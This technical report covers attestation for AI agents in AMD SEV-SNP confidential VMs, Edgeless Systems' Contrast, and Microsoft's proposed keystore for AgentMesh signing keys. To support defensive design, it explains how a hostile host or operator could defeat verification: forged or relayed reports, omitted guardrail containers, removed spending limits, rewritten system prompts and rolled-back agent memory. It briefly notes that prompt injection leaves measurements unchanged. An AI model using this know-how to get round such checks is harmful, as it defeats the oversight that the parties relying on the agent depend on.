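AMD keeps a secret seed for each enrolled provider and derives the VLEK from this seed and a TCB version. It encrypts the key material for one particular chip, and the provider loads it into that chip. The VLEK's certificate identifies the provider's key, not the chip. Asad and colleagues consider the VLEK and the VCEK equivalent as evidence of genuine AMD hardware, but the VLEK is less useful to a regulator who wants to know which machines an operator uses, because reports signed with it need not identify individual processors. The guest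 chooses which key signs its report unless the hypervisor has disabled the VCEK for that guest.

The hypervisor can also set a flag, MaskChipKey, that makes the Secure Processor return reports with zeros in place of a signature. A sound verifier will reject such a report, so a host can use the flag to withhold evidence but not to forge it.

### Checking a report in six steps

Asad and colleagues divide verification into six steps:

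1. Receive the report from the guest.
2. Read the chip identifier, REPORTED_TCB and the processor model, which determine the certificates needed.
3. Fetch the ARK and ASK certificates, the VCEK certificate for this chip and TCB version, and the list of revoked certificates from AMD's Key Distribution Service.
4. Check every signature in the chain and every validity period. Compare the ARK with a trusted copy, compare the chip identifier and TCB version in the VCEK certificate with those in the report, and look for revocations.
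5. Check the VCEK's signature over the first 672 bytes of the report.
6. Compare the contents with what the verifier expects. MEASUREMENT must match a reference value, POLICY must forbid debugging, REPORTED_TCB must meet the minimum, REPORT_DATA must contain the right key or nonce, and VMPL must be the expected level. PLATFORM_INFO and the mitigation vectors must show the required protections.

For a report signed with a VLEK, the verifier fetches the corresponding VLEK certificates instead.

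The first five steps show only that a genuine AMD processor signed the report. Anybody can rent an SEV-SNP guest from a cloud provider, load any software into it and get a report that passes them. Sample code still tends to focus on the cryptography. The example by Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos verifies the certificate chain, checks that the certificate matches the report, and verifies the signature. It does not check for revocation, require a minimum TCB version, or compare MEASUREMENT or REPORT_DATA with an expected value. The example is part of a guide to a software library and is not presented as a complete verifier, but a keystore that used it unchanged would release keys to any guest on any AMD server.

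That example also downloads the root certificate during the check and confirms that it is self-signed. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate, so an attacker who controls the connection to AMD's service could supply a false root and a complete chain beneath it. The danger is more direct with extended reports, because the hypervisor stores the certificates and supplies them with the report. The hypervisor can forge the whole chain unless the verifier checks the root against a copy of AMD's root key that it already has, a practice known as pinning.

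A verifier that skips the revocation check will continue to trust a chip after AMD has revoked its certificate. A verifier also needs a minimum TCB version, or it will accept a server whose report shows vulnerable firmware. One reason to set a minimum is Fabricked, a flaw that lets a malicious host forge reports. Uko reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* that AMD has issued patches for three processor generations.

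If the verifier ignores REPORT_DATA, an attacker can copy a genuine report from the company's approved purchasing agent and send it to the bank with a different public key, without needing a flaw in AMD's hardware. The signature, measurement and firmware version are all correct, but nothing connects them to the attacker's key.

Verifiers also need a source of reference values. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025), an IETF draft from Google, proposed a standard format in which software makers could publish them. The draft was due to expire in January 2026.

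### The identity block

An identity block lets the Secure Processor refuse to finish launching a wrong image, which a verifier would normally discover only after the guest has started. The guest's owner computes the expected measurement and puts it in the block with the expected policy, identifiers for the image and a security version number for the guest. The owner then signs the block with an identity key, and a second key, the author key, can be used to certify the identity key.

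The hypervisor passes the block to the Secure Processor with SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH. The launch fails if the measurement or policy differs, or if the signature is invalid. Otherwise, later reports include a digest of the identity key.

This protects an owner against a mistaken launch, but a hostile hypervisor can leave the block out, because AMD makes it optional. The hypervisor can also modify the image, write a new block and sign it with its own key, since the Secure Processor checks the signature against whichever public key comes with the block. In both cases, the owner's secrets remain safe only if whoever releases them checks that the report contains the right identity key.

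The block also lets a verifier keep a short list of trusted signing keys and a minimum guest version instead of a list of every acceptable measurement. Asad and colleagues describe this as a signing-authority model. It suits an agent whose developer releases frequent updates, but the verifier then accepts any image that the key's holder signs. If the agent's own operator holds the key, the signature adds nothing for an outsider who distrusts that operator. A signature from an independent reviewer would give the outsider more evidence.

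### A formal analysis of the interface

Even if each command is implemented correctly, a hostile hypervisor might still be able to combine the commands in a harmful way. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) uses Tamarin to look for such combinations. Tamarin searches for a sequence of steps that violates a stated property or proves that none exists. The model covers launch, attestation, key derivation, the swapping of pages to disk, and live migration, in which a host moves a running guest to another server. The modeled adversary controls all communication and can steal various keys, but cannot break the cryptography itself.

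AMD's specification lists no security properties for the interface, so Paradžik and colleagues wrote their own and proved 37 of the 42. The keys stay secret unless the adversary steals a key they depend on, and honest parties never use an encryption key twice with the same counter value, because that would expose messages. For guests whose policy forbids migration, the report authenticity and integrity properties also hold.

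The five failures all involve guests that can migrate. To let a guest continue on another server without interruption, SEV-SNP moves the guest's communication keys with it, and its messages to the Secure Processor do not identify a server. An attack on the attestation report proceeds as follows:

1. A guest on server 1 requests a report.
2. Before the Secure Processor on server 1 handles the request, the hypervisor pauses the guest, and the guest moves to server 2.
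3. The hypervisor delivers the original request to the Secure Processor on server 2.
4. That processor accepts the message and signs a report with server 2's chip identifier and firmware version.

The owner concludes that the guest was running on server 2 when it requested the report, although it was on server 1. The other four attacks similarly cause a guest or a Secure Processor to accept a message from a different server. These messages are requests and responses for reports and derived keys.

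Paradžik and colleagues proved a weaker property for guests that can migrate, namely that a valid report came from a guest's request on some server. The chip identifier and COMMITTED_TCB in such a report may describe a different server from the one the guest was running on, but the measurement is still correct.

A simpler attack would remain even if AMD tied each message to a server. A provider could run the guest on a server with vulnerable firmware and move it briefly to a patched server whenever it needs a report, so every report would show current firmware. LAUNCH_TCB might not expose this, because AMD defines it as the version when the guest was created or imported.

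The migration agent, a separate SEV-SNP guest that manages the transfer, must prevent this attack. In the model, the attack disappears when the agent allows migration only between servers with the same TCB version. If a guest's policy allows a migration agent, AMD says the verifier should also check the agent's own attestation report. A verifier who can't check the agent can more simply require a policy that forbids migration agents.

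Paradžik and colleagues did not try these attacks on real hardware, because no open-source hypervisor supported live migration for SEV-SNP guests, and they do not claim that deployed systems are vulnerable. Their model leaves out memory encryption, the RMP, firmware updates and the VLEK, so their proofs cannot rule out attacks that combine migration with a firmware rollback.

The team disclosed its findings to AMD, but the paper records no response. The team had proposed that AMD's specification state the policy a migration agent must enforce. The January 2025 revision still makes the agent responsible for that policy and leaves the method of transfer and its security out of scope.

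### What a verified report establishes

Suppose a keystore sends the purchasing agent a nonce and receives a report that passes all six steps, under a policy that forbids debugging and migration. If AMD's hardware and firmware are sound, the keystore can conclude that the report was signed by an AMD-certified processor running firmware no older than the minimum. It can also conclude that the guest started from the expected image, and that software at the expected privilege level supplied the hash of the agent's public key after the keystore sent the nonce.

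That software may no longer be what the image's developer wrote. Asad and colleagues point out that an intruder who exploits the guest before it requests a report can make the guest commit to the intruder's own key. An intrusion after the report does not appear in it, so the keystore has to decide how long to rely on a report before requesting another. A new report would show a changed firmware version or a deactivated fix, but not an intruder.

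The report identifies the processor by its CHIP_ID but does not give its location. A verifier needs a separate record to learn which building the processor is in and who has access to it.

A verifier also can't tell from the hash in REPORT_DATA where the private key came from. The report would look the same whether the guest generated the key in its protected memory or loaded one that also exists as a file on somebody's laptop. To find out, the verifier has to review the measured software and check how it obtains its keys and whether it ever exports them.

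## Contrast: from the boot image to the running containers

A launch measurement normally ends before the agent starts, so a keystore that receives only this measurement can't determine which agent the guest runs. For the evidence to cover the agent, the measured software has to check whatever it loads next. Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product, does this for containers.

A container is a program that runs from an image, a package of all the files the program needs. Kubernetes runs containers across many servers and groups those that work together into pods. Contrast starts each pod in its own confidential virtual machine, using SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Kubernetes stays on the untrusted side, so the host still controls what starts and when.

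All these guests boot from the same guest image, so a guest that runs a purchasing agent has the same launch measurement as a guest of equal size that runs a web shop. Contrast needs another field of the attestation report to tell them apart.

### From the processor to the container

Before deployment, the workload owner (for a purchasing agent, the company that operates it) uses Contrast's command-line tool to generate a policy for each pod. According to Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast*, the policy lists the digests of the permitted container images, the permitted environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) and the requests that the host may make. The tool puts the policy into a file called the initdata document. It records the file's SHA-256 digest in a manifest, which describes everything the deployment may run. A pod then starts as follows:

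1. The host launches the guest and puts the digest of the initdata document in HOST_DATA. In earlier versions of Contrast, this field held the digest of the policy itself.
2. The guest's kernel mounts the root filesystem, a disk image with Contrast's own programs. The launch measurement doesn't cover this disk directly, but the measured command line contains a hash that the kernel uses to check it.
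3. A program called the initdata processor hashes the document that the host has supplied and compares the result with HOST_DATA. If they differ, it aborts. Otherwise it stores the policy in encrypted memory.
4. The Kata agent starts. This program, which has nothing to do with AI agents, creates containers at the host's request and checks each request against the policy. A separate image puller downloads the container images and checks their digests.
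5. The Contrast Initializer requests an attestation report with a hash of a public key and a nonce in REPORT_DATA, and sends it to the Coordinator.
6. The Coordinator, which also runs in a confidential virtual machine, compares MEASUREMENT and HOST_DATA with the manifest and issues a TLS certificate for the key.

A hostile host could exploit the absence of any one link:

| Link | Enforced by | What the host could do without it |
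|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT to the manifest | Coordinator | Boot a guest whose software ignores the policy |
| Command line to the root filesystem | Guest's kernel | Replace the Kata agent on disk without changing the measurement |
| HOST_DATA to the policy | Initdata processor | Declare the approved digest and supply a different policy |
| HOST_DATA to the manifest | Coordinator | Write its own policy and declare that policy's true digest |
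| Policy to the containers | Kata agent and image puller | Start another agent in a correctly measured guest |
| REPORT_DATA to the key | Coordinator | Present somebody else's genuine report with its own key |

An outsider such as the bank checks the Coordinator with the command-line tool, which contains the Coordinator's reference values. It then accepts programs whose certificates the Coordinator issued, so it doesn't have to examine every pod. Edgeless Systems calls the tool the root of trust because a tampered copy could approve any deployment. The company also warns that attackers may relay genuine evidence from another machine, and advises verifiers to list the chips they accept unless they trust the whole network.

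### What the policy leaves to the host

Edgeless Systems' *Policies* acknowledges that, even under an approved policy, the host can start the listed containers in any order or leave some out. If a company runs a guardrail in a separate container beside its agent, the host can omit the guardrail and the report will look the same. To prevent the agent from running without it, the agent's own code would have to check that it has reached the guardrail before doing any work.

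The host can also drop an environment variable. If that variable sets a spending limit and the agent treats a missing limit as no limit, the host can remove the limit without changing the attestation report. Files that Kubernetes mounts into a container from outside its image get no integrity check.

A flaw in the policy can invalidate the whole chain. OSV's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an error in how the generated policies checked requests to copy files into a guest. A malicious process on the host could overwrite security-critical files and in effect take over the guest. Reports from a compromised guest would still have contained the expected measurement and policy digest. Edgeless Systems fixed the error in version 1.19.1.

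All of these gaps help a hostile host. An operator can mislead the bank more easily, because it writes the policy and can make it permissive. The Coordinator enforces whatever policy it is given, so the bank has to know what the policy permits.

### Checking files that load after boot

Contrast checks its root filesystem with dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature. Whoever builds the disk image divides it into blocks, hashes each block, packs the hashes into new blocks, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. With 4-kilobyte blocks and 32-byte hashes, an image of 2.6 gigabytes needs three levels of hashes. When the kernel reads a block from the disk, it checks the hashes from that block up to the root and returns an error if one doesn't match.

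Verification adds little time to the boot. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) presents an attestation system for SEV-SNP guests in which a full check of a root filesystem of about 2.6 gigabytes added 2.63 seconds. But dm-verity works only for data that never changes, so it suits programs and model weights but not a disk where an agent writes its memory. Any change to the image also changes the root hash, and so changes any measurement or policy that contains the hash.

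Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) handles files that the builder didn't know in advance. The kernel hashes files as programs open or run them and adds the hashes to a log, which a verifier can compare with a list of known files. The log covers the whole guest, so when several customers share a guest, each can see traces of the others' activity. IMA records only files, so if a program receives code over the network and runs it directly from memory, the log has no entry for that code.

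Galanou and colleagues measured IMA's overhead on jobs that compile software. For builds of the OpenSSL library, it was 3.4 percent with 8 jobs running at once and 58 percent with 64. For builds of the Linux kernel, it rose from about 5 percent for a single job to 62 percent for 64. Compilers open thousands of files, so the overhead would probably be much lower for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

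An intruder who controls the kernel could rewrite the IMA log. A virtual TPM that the kernel can't tamper with makes this detectable, because its registers hold a running digest of the log entries, and software can extend a register but can't set it to a chosen value. Like any TPM, it records only the measurements that software sends it, so it misses anything the software doesn't measure.

Galanou and colleagues point out that virtual TPMs typically run outside the guest, under the hypervisor's control, where a hostile host could forge their contents. A Secure VM Service Module can hold a virtual TPM inside the guest, but they consider this hard to adopt because it requires changes to the guest's software and firmware.

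Their own system runs inside an ordinary guest. Small programs in the kernel record selected events, such as which version of a source repository a build downloaded, and a measured component signs the records. A request for fresh evidence about one program's files, policy and log took about 12 milliseconds, including about 5 for the hardware report, so a verifier could ask often. However, an intruder who took over the guest's kernel could falsify the records.

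### Who supplies the expected digest

A verifier needs reference values for all these digests. *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a talk abstract from the open-source conference FOSDEM, notes that these values often come from a third party and that users cannot audit them.

With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get the same bytes, and therefore the same digest. Ordinary builds vary with the time, the machine and the current package versions. Poll and Meyer (2024) recommend fixing package versions in a lock file, building in a sandbox and avoiding tools that allow arbitrary build steps, such as Dockerfiles. Edgeless Systems' *Reproduce released artifacts*, which covers another of the company's products, offers rebuilding as an alternative to trusting the company's release process, but does not completely rule out the build machine affecting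 the result.

In *Deployment verification*, Edgeless Systems tells anyone checking somebody else's Contrast deployment to obtain the Kubernetes definitions, review them and regenerate the manifest with the same version of Contrast. The result should match the operator's manifest byte for byte. The company strongly advises against auditing the manifest directly, because a reader can easily miss small differences between policies. The recommended check requires the operator to disclose its configuration, which an operator that treats its system prompt as a trade secret may refuse to do.

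Even after a match, the bank needs a reviewer whose judgment it trusts to say whether the code is safe to rely on.

Contrast avoids making Edgeless Systems a signing authority for the guest image. Normally, whoever signs SEV-SNP's identity block can later approve a different image. Contrast instead uses a constant value as the signature and calculates a public key for which that signature is valid. According to Edgeless Systems, nobody has the corresponding private key, so nobody can sign a second image under the same public key.

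The manifest also sets minimum firmware versions, and these are harder to find. Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* says that AMD has no accessible way to look up the latest values. Whoever writes the manifest has to download a firmware package, read its release notes and ask the hardware vendor about the remaining components.

An update to the guest's kernel shows how much work reference values create. Suppose that the Linux developers fix a serious bug:

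1. Edgeless Systems builds a guest image with the new kernel. The launch measurement changes completely.
2. The company that runs the purchasing agent installs the new version of Contrast, generates a new manifest and sends it to the Coordinator.
3. The bank's next check fails, because the tool requires the Coordinator's manifest to equal the one the bank already has.
4. The bank installs the new tool, generates the manifest again and reviews the differences. Every other outsider has to do the same, although the agent hasn't changed.

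A manifest can list several sets of reference values, and the Coordinator accepts a guest that matches any of them. Listing the old and new measurements together lets the company replace its guests gradually. But until the company removes the old measurement, the host can keep launching the vulnerable kernel.

According to Edgeless Systems, newer versions of Contrast need fewer reference values because they can calculate the expected measurement for guests with up to 220 virtual processors from a single published value.

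### An agent, component by component

Contrast treats an AI agent like any other containerized program, but an agent has parts that arrive at different times and from different places.

| Component | When a verifier can get evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Runtime | At launch, through the image digest in the policy |
| System prompt | At launch, if the image contains it |
| Model weights | Usually at load |
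| Tool definitions | At launch if the image contains them, at load if a server sends them |
| Memory | Only as a snapshot, because it keeps changing |
| Remote tools and model APIs | Never from this machine's report |

The runtime is the program that sends prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls. HOST_DATA commits the guest to one runtime image at launch, although the image puller checks the files only when it downloads them. If the image includes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, HOST_DATA commits the guest to that prompt too. A developer who wants to edit the prompt without rebuilding the image might put it in a ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object for settings. If Kubernetes mounts the ConfigMap as a file, Contrast doesn't check it, so the host can rewrite the prompt without changing the attestation report.

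Model weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, which makes them awkward to ship in a container image. Measured code can instead load them from a separate disk and compare their digest with an expected value, or mount the disk with dm-verity. *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind* (Mishra, 2026), a set of slides from the vendor Nutanix, proposes checking a signature on the weights. This makes updates convenient, but the guest will load any weights the signer has approved, so its attestation report doesn't identify the model.

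A large model will probably need a GPU, which an SEV-SNP report doesn't cover. Nvidia's H100 can attest itself, but according to Edgeless Systems' *Planned features and limitations*, the program in the container has to request and check that evidence. A verifier who cares about the GPU therefore has to confirm that the measured code makes this check.

Tool definitions list the tools available to the model and describe what they do. When a remote server supplies them, the runtime can hash them and reject any that aren't on an approved list. Without such a list, the server can change what the agent is able to do after the bank has approved it.

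An agent's memory, such as its chat history and its record of past purchases, has to survive restarts, so the guest stores it on a disk that the host provides. Encryption should keep the host from reading it, but OSV's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* (2025) describes how a host could prepare a disk that looked as if the guest had already encrypted it. The disk would open with any passphrase and store everything in plain text or under a key the host knew. Contrast blocked this attack in version 1.12.1, and in 1.13.0 it strengthened the check and added integrity protection for persistent disks.

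The host may be able to restore an old copy of a disk even if the disk is encrypted and has integrity protection, because the guest wrote the old data itself and can't distinguish it from the current data. Edgeless Systems' *Contrast Runtime* warns about this for the disk on which a guest can keep its container images. The Reverse Map Table doesn't protect disks, so if the disk with the agent's memory has the same weakness, a host could restore a budget that the agent has already spent. The bank could guard against this by keeping its own count of the agent's spending.

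Remote tools and model APIs run outside the machine. A TLS certificate identifies the server, but the company behind it can change its software or model at any time. Mishra's design includes a measured policy on which outside addresses the agent may contact, so a verifier can at least learn where the agent's requests may go. If the agent's model runs behind an API, the attestation report covers only the program around the model and leaves out most of what determines the agent's decisions.

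### Between measurement and use

A digest describes a file as it was when a program read it. Suppose an agent's startup code hashes the weights file on a disk the host provides, finds the expected digest, and then opens the file again to load the model. The host can supply the approved weights for the first read and different ones for the second. The code can prevent this by copying the file into private memory once, then hashing that copy and loading the model from it. With dm-verity, the kernel checks each block as it arrives from the disk, so the second read would fail.

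Programs inside the guest can also change what runs there after loading. Contrast's policy prohibits the host from starting extra processes in a container, but it doesn't restrict what the container's own programs do. An agent with a code-execution tool may run a script that its model just wrote. IMA could record the script if the agent saved it as a file, but nobody could have published a reference value for it beforehand.

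Mishra writes, "The TEE protects bytes, not meaning." For example, prompt injection, which hides instructions in a document, changes none of the measured bytes.

The certificate widens the gap further, because the Coordinator checks a pod's report before issuing it and the bank may rely on it long afterwards. The operator can also replace the agent after the bank's check, since anyone with the workload owner's key can set a new manifest. The operator can give up this power by disabling updates, but would then have to start a new deployment to install a security fix.

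Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* describes a record that should expose such a replacement. The Coordinator links each manifest to the previous one by its hash and signs the latest, and the bank's tool downloads the whole history at each check. The bank would learn that a different agent had been running, though perhaps only after it had paid. The record is weaker against the operator than against the host. Contrast derives the signing key from a secret seed, which the owner of a recovery key can decrypt to restart the Coordinator. An operator with that recovery key could probably compute the signing key and sign a history that omits the replacement.

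## Microsoft's keystore for agent signing keys

Contrast certifies a key that a pod presents after it starts. But many agents already have a long-lived signing key by which others recognize them, and an operator has to get this key into an approved guest without leaving a usable copy elsewhere. Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (2026) proposes a keystore for this purpose. An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short document explaining a software design choice, and this one belongs to the Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's open-source software for identifying agents and restricting their actions.

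AgentMesh, the toolkit's identity component, gives each agent an Ed25519 signing key pair and a decentralized identifier (DID), which consists of "did:mesh:" followed by a random hexadecimal number. A registry records each DID's public key. Before two agents work together, one sends the other a random challenge to sign and checks the signature against the registry. The toolkit calls this exchange a handshake.

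### The gap and the proposed components

A successful handshake, like any valid signature, shows only that the other agent holds the registered key. Microsoft says the key may be stored on a disk, in an environment variable or in a secret that the platform mounts as a file, where anyone who compromises the host can copy it. The thief then has all the authority that others have delegated to the agent. According to PyPI, the Python package index, AgentMesh's standard registration writes the agent's identity to a local configuration.

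ADR 0010 splits the fix into three components. The keystore obtains the agent's signing key from a source tied to the hardware. The evidence collector gets attestation evidence from the platform. The verifier checks the evidence and turns it into claims, such as the key's origin and the state of the firmware. A policy can require these claims for sensitive actions. The first version is for SEV-SNP guests on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the interfaces should also work with other clouds and processors later. Agents without a TEE would work as before.

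The record is dated April 26, 2026, and has the status "proposed". The toolkit's index of these records, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, still listed it that way in June 2026, although Microsoft had by then accepted more than a dozen higher-numbered records.

There is little evidence that a working version of the keystore exists. *Microsoft AI Agent Governance Toolkit*, a page of personal notes, lists TEE keystores among the toolkit's features and refers to version 3.3.0, released the day after the record's date. A release that early might include the interfaces, but probably not a tested connection to Azure's hardware. PyPI's *agent-governance-toolkit-core* describes version 4.0.0 and doesn't mention a keystore. In June, a speaker from the toolkit's team wrote in an abstract for the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), "Right now, all agent governance is software." Enterprise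 AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0, Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity* reports that the vendor OPAQUE has combined a standard built on the toolkit with confidential execution, but that is OPAQUE's product, not Microsoft's.

### Three origins for a signing key

ADR 0010 distinguishes keys by their origin. A key service can release an existing key to a guest that has passed attestation (skr, for secure key release), the guest can generate a key inside the TEE (tee_generated), or the agent can use an ordinary software key (local). These options differ in how easily an operator can run the agent and in how many places an attacker could find the key.

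| Key origin | Where copies exist | How many machines can hold the key | What happens at a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | In the key service and in the memory of every guest that received it | As many as satisfy the release policy | The guest attests again and gets the same key |
| Generated inside the TEE | In one guest's memory | One | The key is lost unless the guest saved an encrypted copy |
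| Local | In a file or setting, and possibly in backups | Any number, without the owner's knowledge | The software reads the same key again |

The rows for released and generated keys apply only if the guest's software never exports the key, and confirming that requires reviewing that software.

Microsoft prefers released keys for production on Azure, although it considers generating keys inside the TEE the strongest way to keep a key in one place. The preference makes sense for a company that runs 20 copies of its purchasing agent to handle the load, because all 20 can receive the same released key and appear to the bank as one agent. If each copy generated its own key, the company would need 20 DIDs, because each AgentMesh identity record holds only one current public key.

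Others also have no reason to trust a key that a guest has just generated until someone has checked where it came from. IETF's *Implementation experience* describes this step for TEEP, a protocol for managing software inside TEEs. The device generates its signing key inside the TEE at startup, and the server that manages the device accepts the key only after attestation. AgentMesh would need a similar registration after every restart that produced a new key, or the handshake would fail when the peer compared the key with the registry. The guest also needs a good source of random numbers. IPTF, an Ethereum project, warns in a threat model for signing inside TEEs that weak randomness can make generated keys predictable.

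Key rotation complicates all three origins. Under Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification, keys are due for replacement every 24 hours by default. The agent generates a new key pair, signs a message containing both public keys with the old private key, and keeps its DID. That signature shows only that the holder of the old key approved the new one. An agent could therefore replace a key generated inside a TEE with one stored on a laptop and still produce a valid rotation proof. ADR 0010 does not address rotation, so a verifier would have to demand new attestation evidence for each new key. If a key service releases the key to the agent, the operator would also have to update the key stored there, or the agent would receive the old one at its next restart.

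### From boot to the first signature

On Azure, Key Vault stores the key and Microsoft Azure Attestation (MAA) acts as the verifier. The operator first creates a key in Key Vault, marks it as exportable and attaches a release policy. Key Vault keeps such a key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. A purchasing agent that starts in a new guest would then get its key as follows, according to Microsoft's guide for SEV-SNP guests:

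1. The host launches the guest, and the Secure Processor computes the launch measurement. As the guest boots, its virtual TPM collects further measurements.
2. A client program in the guest obtains the attestation report and sends it to MAA. MAA checks that the report comes from a genuine AMD processor and that the guest meets Azure's requirements for a confidential virtual machine. It returns a signed token with its findings, which is valid for eight hours.
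3. The guest gets an access token from Azure's instance metadata service. This token identifies the virtual machine as an Azure customer's resource and has nothing to do with attestation.
4. The guest sends both tokens to Key Vault. Key Vault checks that the virtual machine has permission to release the key, that the attestation token comes from the issuer in the release policy, and that the token's claims match the policy.
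5. Key Vault encrypts the signing key so that only the holder of a particular private key can decrypt it. It takes the matching public key from the attestation token, where it has the name TpmEphemeralEncryptionKey.
6. The guest decrypts the signing key, and the agent signs its first handshake. The other agent checks the signature against the registry.

A thief who intercepted both tokens would receive only ciphertext because of the encryption in step 5. The eight-hour validity is more of a concern, because an intruder who takes over the guest three hours after MAA's check can still use the old token to obtain the key.

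None of these steps necessarily checks the agent itself. Besides specifying the issuer, the guide's sample policy requires that MAA has found an SEV-SNP guest and that the guest is a compliant Azure confidential virtual machine. The sample in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* has the same two conditions. Every compliant confidential virtual machine on Azure satisfies them, whatever software it runs. Only the access permission limits the key to one customer's machine, and that machine would still receive the key if somebody installed a different agent on it.

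The attestation token contains more than this policy uses. The sample token in Microsoft's guide includes the launch measurement and lists the virtual TPM's registers 0 to 7 as attested. By convention, these registers cover the firmware, its settings and the boot loader, which are all measured well before the agent starts. The sample's HOST_DATA field, which Contrast uses to commit a guest to particular containers, contains only zeros. To make the key depend on the agent, the operator would need a similar chain of checks from the boot image to the agent's code. ADR 0010 postpones support for Azure's confidential containers, including measurements of the workload's policy, to a third phase.

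Release policies can test only whether a claim equals a given value. The sample token reports SNP firmware version 8 and microcode version 115, but a policy cannot require microcode version "115 or higher". To enforce a minimum, the operator would have to list every acceptable version and extend the list whenever Azure updates its servers. An agent that restarted after a server update but before the operator updated the policy would get no key.

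In Microsoft's sample response, the key's release policy is set to "immutable: false", so whoever administers the key can presumably relax the policy later. A bank that had approved the old policy would not notice, because the signatures would look the same. Freezing the policy would prevent this, but the operator could then not add new firmware versions to it.

### Key Vault does not offer Ed25519 keys

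ADR 0010 describes its keystore as releasing the agent's Ed25519 private key through Key Vault, but Azure's documentation does not show that Key Vault can release Ed25519 keys. Microsoft's template for creating a releasable key permits only RSA keys and elliptic-curve keys on P-256, P-256K, P-384 and P-521, and Ed25519 uses a different curve. Microsoft's overview of key types lists only RSA and elliptic-curve keys for vaults, and directs customers who need symmetric keys to a separate product, Managed HSM.

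An implementation can work around this by encrypting the Ed25519 private key under an RSA public key and storing the ciphertext on an ordinary disk. Key Vault releases the RSA private key to an approved guest, which uses it to decrypt the Ed25519 key. The releasable key would have to be RSA because, according to the template, Key Vault's elliptic-curve keys do not support encryption.

The security module protects the RSA key from the moment the key is generated, but it can't show where the Ed25519 key was earlier. If a developer generated the Ed25519 key on a laptop, a copy may still be there, and the guest's evidence would look the same. It would be safer for an attested guest to generate the Ed25519 key, encrypt it under the RSA public key and write only the ciphertext to disk. No readable copy would then exist outside approved guests, and the agent could still restart with the same key.

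Switching AgentMesh to P-256 would make direct release possible, but the toolkit requires Ed25519 for every agent signature.

### The report-data hash, byte by byte

Key Vault's decision at startup does not give other agents any evidence. For them, ADR 0010 proposes that the agent present attestation evidence during the handshake, tied to the agent and the conversation by this hash:

SHA-256("agentmesh-attest-v1" || length of DID || DID || length of challenge ID || challenge ID || nonce || SHA-256(public key))

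The symbol || means that the bytes follow one another directly. Each length takes two bytes, with the more significant byte first. Suppose the purchasing agent has the DID did:mesh:4f1c0a7be2d95386a1c47f0e9b3d6258 and the bank's agent sends a challenge with the ID challenge_9e41c7d2056ab38f. The input to the hash is then 154 bytes long:

| Position | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 19 | The text agentmesh-attest-v1 |
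| 19–20 | 2 | 00 29, which is 41 in hexadecimal |
| 21–61 | 41 | The DID |
| 62–63 | 2 | 00 1A, which is 26 in hexadecimal |
| 64–89 | 26 | The challenge ID |
| 90–121 | 32 | The nonce |
| 122–153 | 32 | The SHA-256 digest of the agent's public key |

The fixed text at the start prevents anyone from reusing a hash that a guest made for another protocol. The lengths show where each field ends. Without them, the fields "ab" and "c" would produce the same bytes as "a" and "bc", so different combinations of DID and challenge ID could have the same hash.

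Two programmers could still implement the formula differently, because ADR 0010 specifies the raw form for the digest of the public key but not for the nonce. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), the draft specification of the handshake, defines the nonce as a text field with 64 hexadecimal digits that represent 32 random bytes. If one agent hashed the raw bytes and the other hashed the digits, their inputs would be 154 and 186 bytes long, and the verifier would reject genuine evidence.

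It is also unclear which nonce belongs in the formula. Microsoft's *ADR 0009* (2025) added an optional freshness nonce to the handshake to prove that evidence is new, and kept the existing nonce to connect a response to its challenge. A SHA-256 hash fills only 32 of the 64 bytes in REPORT_DATA, and ADR 0010 does not specify how to fill the rest.

The verifier cannot read the fields out of the hash. It computes the hash itself, using the DID and public key it expects and the challenge it has just sent, and compares the result with the one in the evidence. The following attempts all fail this comparison:

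- Stale nonce: an attacker records the purchasing agent's evidence on Monday and presents it on Tuesday. The bank's agent computes the hash with Tuesday's nonce, so the values differ.
- Another agent's identity: the company's travel agent runs in an approved guest and produces genuine evidence for its own DID. An attacker presents this evidence as the purchasing agent's. The bank's agent uses the purchasing agent's DID and gets a different hash.
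- Swapped key: an attacker forwards genuine evidence from the purchasing agent but offers a public key of their own. The digest of that key changes the hash. The handshake also fails independently, because the registry contains a different key for this DID.

Microsoft states that the hash also prevents relay attacks. This depends on the private key existing only in approved guests. An attacker with a copy of the key could pass the challenge to the real agent, collect the evidence and sign the handshake elsewhere.

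The hash doesn't include the key's origin either. ADR 0010 lets a policy require a certain origin, but the verifier still needs a review of the measured software to know how the guest obtains its key. A statement of the key's origin from the guest would be only as reliable as that software.

### Who fills REPORT_DATA on Azure

The hash is useful only if the guest can include it in signed evidence. On a plain SEV-SNP guest, the operating system fills REPORT_DATA. On Azure, the paravisor sits between the operating system and the hardware, and Microsoft does not explain in its guide whether the operating system or the paravisor fills the field.

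The sample token suggests that the paravisor fills REPORT_DATA. The report in the token comes from privilege level 0, which is normally reserved for a trusted layer. The token's SEV-SNP section contains a public key named HCLAkPub and a description of the virtual machine. REPORT_DATA ends in zeros, as it would if its first half held a 32-byte hash of this information. The guest-supplied nonce is in a different section, next to the virtual TPM's encryption key.

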